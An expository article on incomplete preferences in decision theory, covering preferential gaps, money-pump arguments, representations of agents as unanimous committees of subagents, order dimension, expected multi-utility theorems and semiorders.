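# Incomplete Preferences, Subagents and Exploitation in Sequential Trade

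## Preferences with gaps, and what an agent does when offered a trade

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The standard theory of rational choice excludes such agents by assuming completeness, which means that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Leonard Savage, who built one of the founding systems of modern decision theory in 1954, already worried about how to tell indifference from a missing comparison. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) counts him, with Aumann, Bewley and Mandler, among those who deny that rationality requires completeness.

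Some writers hold that an agent with incomplete preferences is really several subagents, each with complete preferences, and others dispute this. Writers also disagree about whether a trader can use a well-chosen series of offers to leave such an agent poorer than it needed to be.

### Telling a gap from indifference

Take an apple and an orange, and write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as preferred as Y". Assume that ≽ is a preorder. This means that every option is at least as preferred as itself (reflexivity), and that whenever X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, also X ≽ Z (transitivity). A preorder need not rank every pair, so two options can stand in any of these relations:

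| Relation | Symbol | Holds when |
|---|---|---|
| Strict preference | X ≻ Y | X ≽ Y, but not Y ≽ X |
| Indifference | X ∼ Y | X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X |
| Preferential gap | X ∥ Y | neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X |

Completeness is the condition that the bottom row never occurs: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.

The last two rows are defined differently but can look the same in behaviour, since someone indifferent between the fruits might take either, and so might someone with a gap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book that defends the standard axioms, points out that relabelling all of an orthodox agent's indifferences as gaps would make it no easier to exploit. The usual practical test is to add a dollar to one option, which would make an indifferent person prefer it but might leave someone with a gap still without a preference.

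Let A be the apple, B the orange, A+ the apple plus a dollar, and A− the apple minus a dollar. Gustafsson calls adding the dollar a sweetening and subtracting it a souring, though anything the agent cares about could replace the money. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B. Since A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, we get A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So the extra dollar makes the agent strictly prefer the apple to the orange, or A+ ≻ B.

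This proof doesn't apply to a gap because it starts from A ≽ B, which a gap rules out. We can conclude only that B is not at least as preferred as A+, since otherwise B would also be at least as preferred as A. The dollar may tip the choice towards the apple, or the gap may remain. For example, someone torn between two careers can stay just as torn when one employer adds a dollar to the salary. Gustafsson includes this insensitivity in his definition of a gap. If every souring of either option would settle the choice, he treats the pair as a case of indifference.

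Preferential gaps are not transitive. The agent can have a gap between A+ and B and another between B and A, and still strictly prefer A+ to A. The money-pump arguments against gaps depend on this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sorts gaps in preferences by how they might be resolved. Sometimes the agent already has a ranking and would find it with a little reflection. Sometimes the agent could settle the comparison in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Other gaps seem impossible to resolve. The entry's example is a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

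Defenders of completeness reply that "people, in the end, make choices", as *Constructive Decision Theory* records. That is true, but the reply is weak. If someone picks an apple over an orange, her choice doesn't show whether adding a dollar to the orange would have changed her mind. The reply is stronger if preference is defined as whatever gets chosen, because that definition leaves little room for gaps. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) makes the same distinction, on which incompleteness is natural for psychological preference but less so for preference revealed in choice.

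Some evidence suggests that people lack the complete rankings the theory gives them. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe an experiment about two programmes for cleaning a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, the other partially for $250,000. When the experimenters asked 104 people to choose between them, 48% chose the full clean-up. They asked another 170 people to name the figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% gave answers that implied a preference for the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke read such reversals as a sign that people often have no clear preference. That seems reasonable, but the experiment isn't the souring test, and people who hold a definite preference under each way of asking could produce the same results.

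### Cycles and the classic money pump

Strict preferences in a preorder cannot form a cycle. Suppose A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. The first two preferences imply A ≽ B and B ≽ C, so A ≽ C by transitivity. But C ≻ A means, by definition, that A ≽ C is false. The same argument rules out longer cycles, so calling a preorder "cycle-free" is redundant.

The condition can only rule out relations that are not transitive. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because he cannot taste the difference, but who can tell one from three and prefers three. His preferences are not transitive, but they contain no circle of strict preferences. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, uses a stronger no-cycle condition, roughly that no circle of "at least as preferred" may contain a strict preference.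 The coffee drinker's preferences violate it. Bradley argues that once completeness is dropped, rationality requires only this stronger condition, not full transitivity. An agent whose preferences form a preorder meets it automatically.

The traditional objection to cyclic preferences is that they cost the agent money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the swap. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer, and the trader can start over. Gustafsson traces the example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. In his retelling, a dean charges a new professor $20 for each swap of contract.

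As it stands, this works only on short-sighted agents. A money pump is supposed to work on an agent that knows all the offers in advance, and such an agent can look ahead. The tool for studying this is a decision tree, a diagram in which each point of choice (a node) branches into the available options and each path ends in an outcome. In backward induction, you work out what the agent would choose at the last node, take that choice as given at the node before, and so on back to the start.

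If a refusal ends the dealing, an agent facing the three swaps can reason backward from the last one, where it would pay to turn B into A. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A less three dollars, while refusing it leaves C less one dollar. The agent prefers C to A, and presumably still does at these prices, so it would refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between A and C less one dollar. The agent accepts and stops there, so it has paid a dollar for something it preferred and has not been money-pumped.

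The trader can fix this by rearranging the offers, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz showed in 2020. Their version also starts with A, and any acceptance ends the dealing:

| Node | Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay a dollar and keep A | A− | Go to node 2 |
| 2 | Swap A for B | B | Go to node 3 |
| 3 | Swap A for C | C | A |

At node 3 the agent would take C, since it prefers C to A. Node 2 is then in effect a choice between B and C, and it would take B. Node 1 is therefore in effect a choice between A−, which is A less a dollar, and B. The agent prefers A− to B, so it pays the dollar at node 1 because it foresees that it would otherwise end up with B. If it had turned down every offer, it would have kept both A and the dollar.

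Gustafsson calls a pump of this kind forcing, meaning that rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. In a non-forcing pump, every step is rationally permitted but at least one is not required, so the agent might walk away and the trader might get nothing. An agent whose preferences form a preorder has no cycle, so the pump in the table cannot be used against it. Exploiting gaps takes a different pump, and much of the argument is over whether such a pump can be forcing.

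Backward induction also judges the options at a node only by what the agent can still reach from there, regardless of what it passed up earlier. Gustafsson calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability.

### What to do at a gap

A strict preference settles a choice. Indifference leaves it open, but any small change would settle it. A gap gives no such guidance, and nothing in the definitions above determines what an agent with an apple does when someone offers it an orange. You have to add a rule, and different writers add different ones:

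- The stay-put rule: keep what you have unless someone offers you something you strictly prefer.
- The permissive rule: you may accept any swap unless the new option is strictly worse than what you have.
- The history rule: never choose an option strictly worse than one you earlier turned down.

*Why Subagents?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the stay-put rule in its example of a committee that has a gap between two pizza toppings and keeps whichever it has. In related work in economics, Gerasimou's *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (2012) uses incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with the status quo or put off choosing. The permissive rule applies a standard principle to one swap at a time. Gustafsson states this principle as the Maximization Rule, under which you may choose an option exactly when no other available option is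 strictly preferred to it. The history rule makes past refusals matter, which conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, so someone who accepts that principle will not accept the rule as a way to avoid exploitation.

Much of the dispute depends on which rule a writer assumes an agent follows when its preferences have a gap. If two writers describe agents with identical preferences but give them different rules, one agent can lose a dollar where the other doesn't.

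They can also disagree about what counts as losing. An agent suffers a sure loss when it ends up with A− although it could have kept A by refusing every trade. It misses a sure gain when it ends up with A although it could have traded up to A+. Suppose a trader offers an orange for the agent's apple, and would then give an apple and a dollar for the orange. An agent that applies the stay-put rule to each offer separately refuses the first swap and never reaches the second. It misses out on a dollar but loses nothing to the trader. Gustafsson counts only the sure loss as exploitation. He argues that missing a gain cannot by itself prove irrationality, because in some infinite series of trades even clearly rational preferences lead an agent to miss something better.

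*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never forgoes a sure gain. The first standard is fairly lenient, because an agent can meet it even if its preferences permit a sure loss, as long as they never compel one.

### Why one utility function is not enough

The theory that rules gaps out is expected utility theory, in the form John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it in the 1940s. Its objects are lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. (An apple for certain is a lottery with one outcome.) Write pX + (1−p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The axioms are:

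- Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is strictly preferred to Y, and Y is strictly preferred to some other mixture of them.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome o, such that

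$$X \succeq Y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o),$$

where $p_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome o in lottery X.

A gap rules this out because the two sums are numbers, and of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other. If the apple and the orange have different utilities, the agent strictly prefers one of them. If they have the same utility, the agent is indifferent, so adding a dollar to the apple would settle the choice, but by assumption it doesn't. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that completeness was a strong assumption. They ask the reader to accept only "for the moment" an individual whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete", in a passage that Cailloux and Destercke reproduce.

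Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity with money pumps or similar arguments. His arguments for the last three assume that completeness is already established, so if his money pump against gaps fails, these arguments no longer support those axioms either.

A single utility function can't represent incomplete preferences, but a set of them might. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* describes such sets as the dominant way to represent incomplete preferences. Each function can then be assigned to a separate agent, as *Why Subagents?* does with its committee. According to *Why Not Subagents?*, a later essay on the subject, the idea began with a puzzle about what utility function the world's financial markets maximize, since it seems that they should maximize one if nobody can exploit them. The earlier essay's answer was that there is none,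 because a market has incomplete preferences, and that any inexploitable system of this sort can be viewed as a committee of utility maximizers.

That answer conflates two questions. The first is whether an agent whose preferences form a preorder with gaps must consist of subagents. The second is whether a trader who knows those preferences can exploit the agent.

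## The pizza committee: incomplete preferences described as a unanimous vote

The main example in John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) is a customer choosing a pizza. She prefers pepperoni, mushroom or both to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either one alone. She has a gap between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, where she follows the stay-put rule.

Wentworth draws these preferences as a graph with arrows from worse options to better ones. The customer prefers one pizza to another when a path of arrows leads from the second to the first. No path connects pepperoni and mushroom in either direction.

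Since the graph has no cycles, we can line the pizzas up so that every arrow points forward, which computer scientists call topological sorting. We can then use each pizza's place in the line as its utility: 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. Whenever the customer prefers one pizza to another, the one she prefers has the higher number. But a higher number doesn't always mean a preference. Mushroom has a higher number than pepperoni, for example, but she doesn't prefer either to the other, and we could have switched their numbers.

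Wentworth objects that a weak utility function treats the gap as a preference we haven't discovered yet. The customer may have no hidden preference to discover, and may simply want to keep what she has. So he replaces her with a committee of two, and gives each member a veto:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member's utility | Mushroom member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
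| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A member vetoes any change that lowers its own number. Switching from cheese to pepperoni raises the pepperoni member's number and leaves the mushroom member's unchanged, so the change passes. The pepperoni member vetoes a switch from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse. Checking the remaining pairs shows that the committee has exactly the customer's preferences. At one point Wentworth requires the better option to be higher for every member, which is too strong here because the mushroom member gains nothing when pepperoni replaces cheese. He also gives the rule that works, which is that no member's number may fall. If none falls and at least one rises, the committee strictly prefers the change, and if none changes, it is indifferent.

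The veto also protects the committee against a sure loss. No swap it accepts lowers anyone's number, so no series of accepted swaps can leave it with something strictly worse than what it started with. If a customer with the same preferences follows the permissive rule and swaps pepperoni for mushroom, this argument no longer covers her.

### Hidden state, and wealth in a market

Wentworth wants to use gaps to explain path-dependent preferences, which depend on how the agent got to where it is. In his example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. As preferences between two cities, these contradict each other, so Wentworth treats "New York, coming from Washington" and "New York, coming from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller can't move between the two New Yorks, so he puts a gap there. Boston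 has to be split in the same way, because a single Boston would be worse than one New York and better than the other, and transitivity would then rank the two New Yorks. Wentworth uses the term "hidden state" for whatever distinguishes situations that look the same from outside.

In a financial market, the hidden state is how wealth is distributed among the traders. Suppose Ann keeps all her wealth in shares and Ben keeps all of his in bonds. Shares and bonds cost $10 each, and each trader starts with ten. In one history, every share pays a $10 dividend, which Ann reinvests, so together they hold 20 shares and 10 bonds. In another, every bond pays $10 instead, which Ben reinvests, so they hold 10 shares and 20 bonds. If prices are $10 again in both histories, their total wealth is $300 in each, but their combined portfolios differ. A single utility maximizer would have chosen the same portfolio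 both times, unless it was indifferent between the two. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent.

Ann and Ben will never agree to move wealth from one of them to the other, so the market has a gap between any two ways of dividing the same wealth. Its subagents are the traders. According to *Why Subagents?*, the market will accept an outside offer if the traders can respond to it in a way that leaves nobody worse off, trading among themselves if necessary.

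You can always remove cycles from an agent's graph by adding more hidden state. If every history gets its own state, no series of trades can lead back to an earlier state, so the graph has no cycle even if the agent pays a dollar each time its trades return it to the goods it started with. Requiring the graph to be free of cycles therefore rules something out only if we have independent grounds for treating two histories as the same state. We have such grounds for a market, because we can find out who owns what, but it is much less clear which differences in a person's moods or memories should count as different states.

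### Every preorder has a committee

Wentworth claims that a unanimous committee can represent any consistent preferences. This is true of every preorder, whether it has finitely or infinitely many options, and the proof is short. Create one member for each option x, and let that member assign utilities as follows:

$$v_x(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y\succeq x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

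We have to show that a ≽ b exactly when no member objects to replacing b with a, that is, when v_x(a) ≥ v_x(b) for every x.

Suppose first that a ≽ b. Then no member objects. A member x could object only if it gave 1 to b and 0 to a. But if it gives 1 to b, then b ≽ x, so a ≽ x by transitivity, and it gives 1 to a as well.

Now suppose that nobody objects. The member for option b assigns 1 to b, because b ≽ b by reflexivity. Since it doesn't object, it must also assign 1 to a, which means a ≽ b, as required.

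The converse also holds, because any committee that votes in this way has reflexive and transitive preferences. So an agent's preferences form a preorder if and only if we can describe the agent as a unanimous committee. The description is therefore weak evidence about what the agent is like, since it adds nothing once we know that the agent's preferences form a preorder.

The members in the proof are also strange subagents. They meet the definition because they have complete preferences, but each one only tests whether an option is at least as good as x, and is indifferent among the options that pass. For the pizzas, the proof gives four members. The cheese member gives every pizza a 1, so it never objects. The member for the pizza with both toppings objects to giving that pizza up, but the pepperoni and mushroom members between them already block every such change. Removing the cheese and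 both-toppings members, which are superfluous, leaves Wentworth's committee.

Other committees fit the customer equally well. Suppose one member ranks the pizzas, from worst to best, as cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both, and another ranks them as cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both. They disagree only about pepperoni and mushroom, so a unanimous vote again gives the customer's preferences. Each ranking is one of the weak utility functions that Wentworth rejected. Neither alone represents the customer's preference gap between pepperoni and mushroom, but the two together do. The member who ranks mushroom above pepperoni also prefers pepperoni to cheese, whereas Wentworth's mushroom member is indifferent between pepperoni and cheese. We can't determine from the customer's preferences which of these two mushroom members she "really" has.

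### How many members a committee needs

Her preferences do determine the smallest number of members that will work. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that you can extend any partial order, which is a preorder without ties between different options, to a complete ranking that reverses none of its preferences. For any gap between x and y, you can add either "x above y" or "y above x" before extending the order, so some of the complete rankings put x higher and others put y higher.

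So a partial order consists of exactly the preferences that all its complete rankings share. In 1941, Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced the dimension of a partial order, which is the smallest number of complete rankings needed to recover it this way. Wentworth calls this the order dimension. The idea extends to preorders if we treat options the agent is indifferent between as a single option. Letting committee members rank options as tied, as Wentworth does, doesn't reduce the number of members needed.

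The pizza example has order dimension two, because a single ranking would leave no gap in the preferences. The committee may need more members if each can apply only a yes-or-no test. A ranking of four pizzas from worst to best has order dimension one, but it takes three such tests to reproduce it.

With three toppings, two members may no longer be enough. Suppose the toppings are pepperoni (1), mushroom (2) and olives (3). Let aᵢ be the pizza with only topping i, and let bᵢ be the pizza with the other two. If an agent prefers one pizza to another exactly when the first has all the second's toppings and at least one more, then it prefers bⱼ to aᵢ whenever i and j differ, and every other pair among these six pizzas is a gap.

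Three members are enough, since we can have one for each topping. To see that two are not, start with the gap between aᵢ and bᵢ. Some member must rank aᵢ above bᵢ, because otherwise nobody would object to replacing aᵢ with bᵢ. This has to happen for each of the three toppings. If there were only two members, one of them would have to do it for two toppings, say 1 and 2. That member would rank a₁ above b₁ and a₂ above b₂. But it must also respect the agent's preferences, which put b₁ above a₂ and b₂ above a₁. Its ranking would then go in a circle:

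$$a_1 > b_1 > a_2 > b_2 > a_1.$$

The same argument with n toppings and 2n pizzas shows that the committee needs n members. Hiraguchi proved in 1951 that this is the worst case: with four or more options, the order dimension is at most half the number of options. A theorem that Robert Dilworth published in 1950 implies that the order dimension also can't exceed the size of the largest group of options that all have gaps with one another. For the six pizzas, both bounds are three.

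A committee always exists, but finding the smallest one can be hard. Efficient methods can check whether two members are enough. Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that the same problem is NP-complete for three members or any larger fixed number, so every known method can become impractically slow as the number of options grows.

Some later writing on subagents defines a committee more strictly, as a product of total orders. On this definition, every combination of places in the members' rankings must correspond to an option. The four pizzas meet this requirement because the menu includes every combination of the two toppings, including neither. If the pizza with both toppings is removed, the remaining three no longer meet it. The customer still has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, and Wentworth's two members still represent the customer by unanimous vote.

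But these three options can't form a product. The number of options in a product equals the numbers of places in the members' rankings multiplied together, and three is prime. One member's ranking would need three places and any others only one, so the preferences would reduce to a single ranking without a gap. A theorem about products therefore doesn't necessarily apply to every agent that a unanimous committee can represent.

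### When the options are lotteries

Wentworth's essay leaves out uncertainty. He conjectured that an inexploitable system facing uncertainty can be represented by a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers. He called the problem wide open, although economists had already answered part of it.

The proof with yes-or-no tests still works when the options are lotteries, but its members need not maximize expected utility. A committee of expected-utility maximizers is a set U of utility functions on outcomes such that, for all lotteries p and q,

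$$p\succeq q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad E_p(u)\ge E_q(u)\ \text{ for every } u\in U,$$

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. Every committee of this kind satisfies the independence axiom. If you mix both p and q with a third lottery and give the third lottery probability 1−λ, then the difference between the two expected utilities shrinks from E_p(u) − E_q(u) to λ times that amount. Its sign stays the same, so no member changes its vote. An agent that violates independence therefore has no committee of expected-utility maximizers, even if its preferences form a preorder.

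Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, looked for a single utility function instead of a committee. The function had to give the better lottery a higher expected utility whenever the agent has a strict preference, and equal expected utilities whenever it is indifferent. This is the counterpart of Wentworth's weak utility function for lotteries, and it also fails to show where the agent has a gap in its preferences. The customer has a gap between pepperoni and mushroom, but if we add up the two pizza members' utilities, the toppings get equal totals, as if she were indifferent. If we count the pepperoni member twice, pepperoni gets the higher total, as if she preferred it. Both ways of adding agree with all the preferences she does have.

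Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, used a set of utility functions, which preserves the gaps in the preferences. They assume that the preferences form a preorder and satisfy independence and continuity. Continuity here means that if each lottery in one convergent sequence is at least as preferred as its counterpart in another, the same holds for their limits. The possible prizes must also form a compact space, as any finite set does. Under these assumptions a set U always exists. They also show that U is unique in a well-defined sense, although you can still rescale a member's utilities, or add a member whose utility is the sum of two others', without changing the agent's preferences. A later paper, *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022), explicitly interprets such preferences as the unanimous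 verdict of a family of complete ones.

Whether a committee exists can depend on the continuity condition. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, study a weaker condition, which only concerns what happens as you gradually change the proportions in a mixture. Together with independence, it guarantees a committee of expected-utility maximizers if the space of lotteries has countable dimension, so there is still a committee for any finite menu. (Dimension here is geometric, not the number of members.) But they show that in every space of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy both conditions and have no such committee.

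Wentworth asked for Bayesian committee members, so each would need probabilities for the possible states of the world as well as a utility function. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for this setting and gets a set of expected utilities in which the value of a prize may depend on the state. At least one of them must separate into a probability distribution and a utility function, but Nau has to strengthen another axiom to guarantee that all of them do.

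All these theorems start from axioms, whereas Wentworth starts from the assumption that nobody can exploit the system. Connecting the two would require showing that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited if it violates independence. Gustafsson's money pump for independence doesn't show this, because it assumes completeness. The conjecture might still be true, but the theorems about lotteries don't prove it.

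### A coin flip between two unwanted trades

Harvey Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023) gives a reason to doubt independence when preferences have gaps. Mira has five marbles and five matchsticks and would like more of both. She would gladly give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles. But when someone offers her four matchsticks for two of her marbles, she has a gap between accepting and refusing, and adding a fifth matchstick wouldn't make her prefer the trade. She also has a gap when someone offers her four marbles for two of her matchsticks. Lederman then offers her the Hard Game, in which a fair coin toss determines which of the two trades she makes.

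He argues that Mira shouldn't prefer the Hard Game to what she has, because she doesn't prefer either of its possible results. He relies on Negative Dominance, the principle that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer at least one of its possible outcomes to at least one of the other's. Every plausible decision theory satisfies this principle when preferences are complete.

Independence implies the opposite. The pair (4, −2) means that Mira gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and (0, 0) means that she keeps what she has. She values each additional matchstick or marble equally and neither seeks nor avoids risk.

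1. She is indifferent between (0, 0) and a coin flip that wins or loses her four matchsticks. The same is true of a coin flip for four marbles.
2. By independence, she is also indifferent between (0, 0) and an even mixture of the two coin flips. This mixture gives her (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4), each with probability 1/4.
3. Now improve two of the prizes. Add four marbles to (−4, 0), making it (−4, 4), and add four matchsticks to (0, −4), making it (4, −4). Mira strictly prefers the improved gamble to the original one, and therefore to (0, 0).
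4. A coin flip between (−4, 4) and (0, 4) puts only matchsticks at risk, so she values it at its average, (−2, 4). A coin flip between (4, 0) and (4, −4) puts only marbles at risk, so she values it at (4, −2). By independence, the improved gamble is exactly as good as a coin flip between (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the Hard Game.

So Mira must strictly prefer the Hard Game to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves the conflict under much weaker assumptions, which allow for risk aversion and for goods that lose value as she gets more of them.

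We can see the source of the conflict by giving Mira a committee. Suppose that one member counts a matchstick as 3 and a marble as 1, while the other does the reverse:

| Change | Member who favours matchsticks | Member who favours marbles |
|---|---|---|
| (4, −2) | 10 | −2 |
| (−2, 4) | −2 | 10 |
| Fair coin flip between them | 4 | 4 |

One member or the other vetoes each trade, but both vote for the coin flip. However the coin lands, one of them will then wish Mira had kept what she had.

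This would make sense if the members were two people, since each could expect to gain. Lederman accepts that this reasoning has some appeal for people, but he doubts that it carries over to abstract dimensions such as marbles and matchsticks, whose "interests" hardly count in the same way. He seems right, and that is a problem for subagents that exist only in our description of Mira. We can use them to calculate that she prefers the coin flip, but we can't justify the preference by saying it is good for each of them. A defender of independence has to say that Mira values something about the gamble other than its prizes.

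*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) presents a related conflict in which the parties are actual people. It concerns which outcomes are better rather than what an agent prefers. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and a slightly improved artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people becomes the artist and which the banker. In the other, it decides whether both get the improved artist's life or both become bankers. The second lottery gives each person a better prospect, but each of its outcomes is incomparable with each outcome of the first. Tarsney and colleagues use this case to argue against incomparability, but they concede that its defenders would most naturally give up Negative Dominance instead, especially if they think incomparability is indeterminacy between several complete rankings.

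Mira could also keep Negative Dominance and give up independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that a fairly strong theory of this kind is consistent. In this theory, an agent who can compare all of a lottery's prizes values the lottery at its average. Mira would welcome a coin flip between gaining four of each item and losing two of each, because its average is (1, 1). The Hard Game has the same average, but Mira can't compare its two prizes, so she has no preference between the game and what she already has.

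This version of Mira is a counterexample to the claim that we can model every agent with preordered preferences as a set of expected-utility subagents. Her preferences over lotteries form a preorder, so a committee of yes-or-no members represents them. But she violates independence, so no committee of expected-utility maximizers can represent them. It is an open question whether she is also rational. Lederman doubts whether the theory is ultimately correct, and giving up independence is a considerable drawback, since the principle is plausible in its own right.

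Another way out keeps both principles and brings back the yes-or-no tests, this time with members who maximize expected utility. One member gives utility 1 to any outcome in which Mira has at least as many marbles and at least as many matchsticks as she has now, and 0 to everything else. This member gives both prizes of the Hard Game a 0, so it vetoes the coin flip. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that independence and Negative Dominance both hold if the committee includes every utility function that never penalizes having more of either item. But Mira then no longer values a gamble by the average number of marbles it yields, even when only marbles are at stake. For example, the same member would veto a coin flip between winning a hundred marbles and losing one.

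## One evaluator with limited time: gaps without subagents

Every preorder has a unanimous committee that reproduces it, but the agent may still have no parts that vote. Critics of subagents point out that a preorder could also come from missing information, indifference or limits on computation. None of these requires subagents, since a single evaluator can also be short of information or time.

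One reply is that the committee describes an agent's behaviour, not its mechanism, just as expected utility theory describes a consistent agent's choices without claiming that the agent stores a utility function. If the committee only describes behaviour, it applies equally well to an agent that is short of time and to one that actually has subagents.

But *Why Subagents?* went further and offered the argument as a theoretical basis for the idea that people have many subagents with competing wants, which constantly negotiate over what the person does. A description of behaviour can't support this. Real committees negotiate, but being able to model an agent as a committee doesn't show that the agent contains anything that negotiates.

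A related worry is that the representation theorem covers so many agents that we may learn little about any of them from it. Defenders answer by comparing preferences with an electric field, in which moving an electron between two points takes the same energy along any path. Most conceivable fields lack this property, so learning that a field has it is informative. Defenders are right that learning that an agent's preferences contain no cycle is informative in the same way, but it shows only that the preferences are orderly, and a single evaluator can have orderly preferences too.

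### A program that estimates one value per option

Consider a program that estimates a single value v for each option, with a margin of error e. It reports a preference only if the error ranges of the two options don't overlap:

$$X \succ Y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad v(X)-e > v(Y)+e.$$

Give it three options, Low, Middle and High:

| Option | Estimate | Range with error ±1 | Range with error ±0.1 |
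|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 9 to 11 | 9.9 to 10.1 |
| Middle | 11.5 | 10.5 to 12.5 | 11.4 to 11.6 |
| High | 13 | 12 to 14 | 12.9 to 13.1 |

With an error of ±1, the program has a gap between Low and Middle and another between Middle and High, but it prefers High to Low. These preferences form a preorder if we count each option as weakly preferred to itself. They are transitive because if X beats Y by more than 2 and Y beats Z by more than 2, then X beats Z by more than 4.

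So the program has a committee, and two members are enough. One ranks the options, from worst to best, as Low, High, Middle, and the other ranks them as Middle, Low, High. They agree that High is better than Low but disagree about where Middle belongs.

If the program runs until its error falls to ±0.1 and its estimates stay the same, every gap closes and a single ranking describes the program completely. We no longer need a second committee member to describe it, but we haven't removed anything from the program, which had only one evaluator all along.

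The same program can reproduce the pizza customer's preferences. If it estimates the value of cheese at 0, pepperoni at 10, mushroom at 11 and both toppings at 20, each with an error of ±1, then only the ranges for pepperoni and mushroom overlap, so that pair is the only gap. We therefore can't tell from her preferences among the four pizzas whether she has two subagents or one imprecise evaluator.

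We also can't infer how many parts an agent has from the size of the smallest committee that represents its preferences. Issie Rabinovitch proved in 1978 that three members are always enough if every option has the same margin of error. If some options have larger margins than others, the preferences still form a preorder, but Kenneth Bogart, Rabinovitch and William Trotter showed in 1976 that the number of members needed then has no upper limit. So some programs with one evaluator have preferences that we could describe only with a committee of a hundred.

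Defenders of subagents also argue from how such systems arise. If a system consists of subagents with vetoes, evolution can change the subagents one at a time without ever creating a cycle. A system built some other way avoids cycles only if it happens to behave like a committee, and a small change might stop it from doing so. They conclude that we should expect a system that behaves like a committee to be built as one.

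The program is a counterexample. Its preferences form a preorder whatever its estimates and margins of error are. If it also follows the stay-put rule, it never accepts a series of swaps that leaves it with something strictly worse. It gets this protection from comparing numbers, which one evaluator can do as well as several. Subagents may still be common in nature, but the argument from safe evolution gives no more reason to expect them than to expect a single evaluator.

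### Indifference and differences too small to notice

Indifference doesn't belong on the critics' list because it leaves the preorder complete. If the program computes exactly the same value for two options and we record this as indifference, a single utility function still represents the preorder on any finite menu.

In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce imagined a long row of cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the last. People can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, though they can tell the first from the last. Luce introduced semiorders to describe preferences where some differences are too small to notice. On a finite menu, preferences form a semiorder when each option has a value and the agent prefers one option to another only if the first option's value exceeds the second's by more than a fixed threshold. The program's preferences are a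 semiorder with a threshold of 2e.

In a semiorder, strict preference is transitive but the absence of a preference is not. Recording every absence as indifference makes the agent's preferences complete but not transitive, as with the coffee drinker, while recording every absence as a gap makes them transitive but not complete. Both records describe the same choices, so we need something like the souring test to choose between them. A penny would presumably settle the coffee drinker's choice between one lump and two, because he can count money even though he can't taste the extra sugar. The program's estimate is too rough for a bonus worth 0.1 to make a difference, so raising Low from 10 to 10.1 still leaves it unranked against Middle.

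Gustafsson points out that you can sometimes tell two options apart indirectly, by comparing each with a third. A cup with one lump tastes noticeably different from a cup with three, but a cup with two lumps doesn't, so you can tell one lump from two. Similarly, in the program, High beats Low but doesn't beat Middle, which suggests that Middle is better than Low. In a semiorder such clues never conflict, so with enough other options for comparison we could recover a complete ranking.

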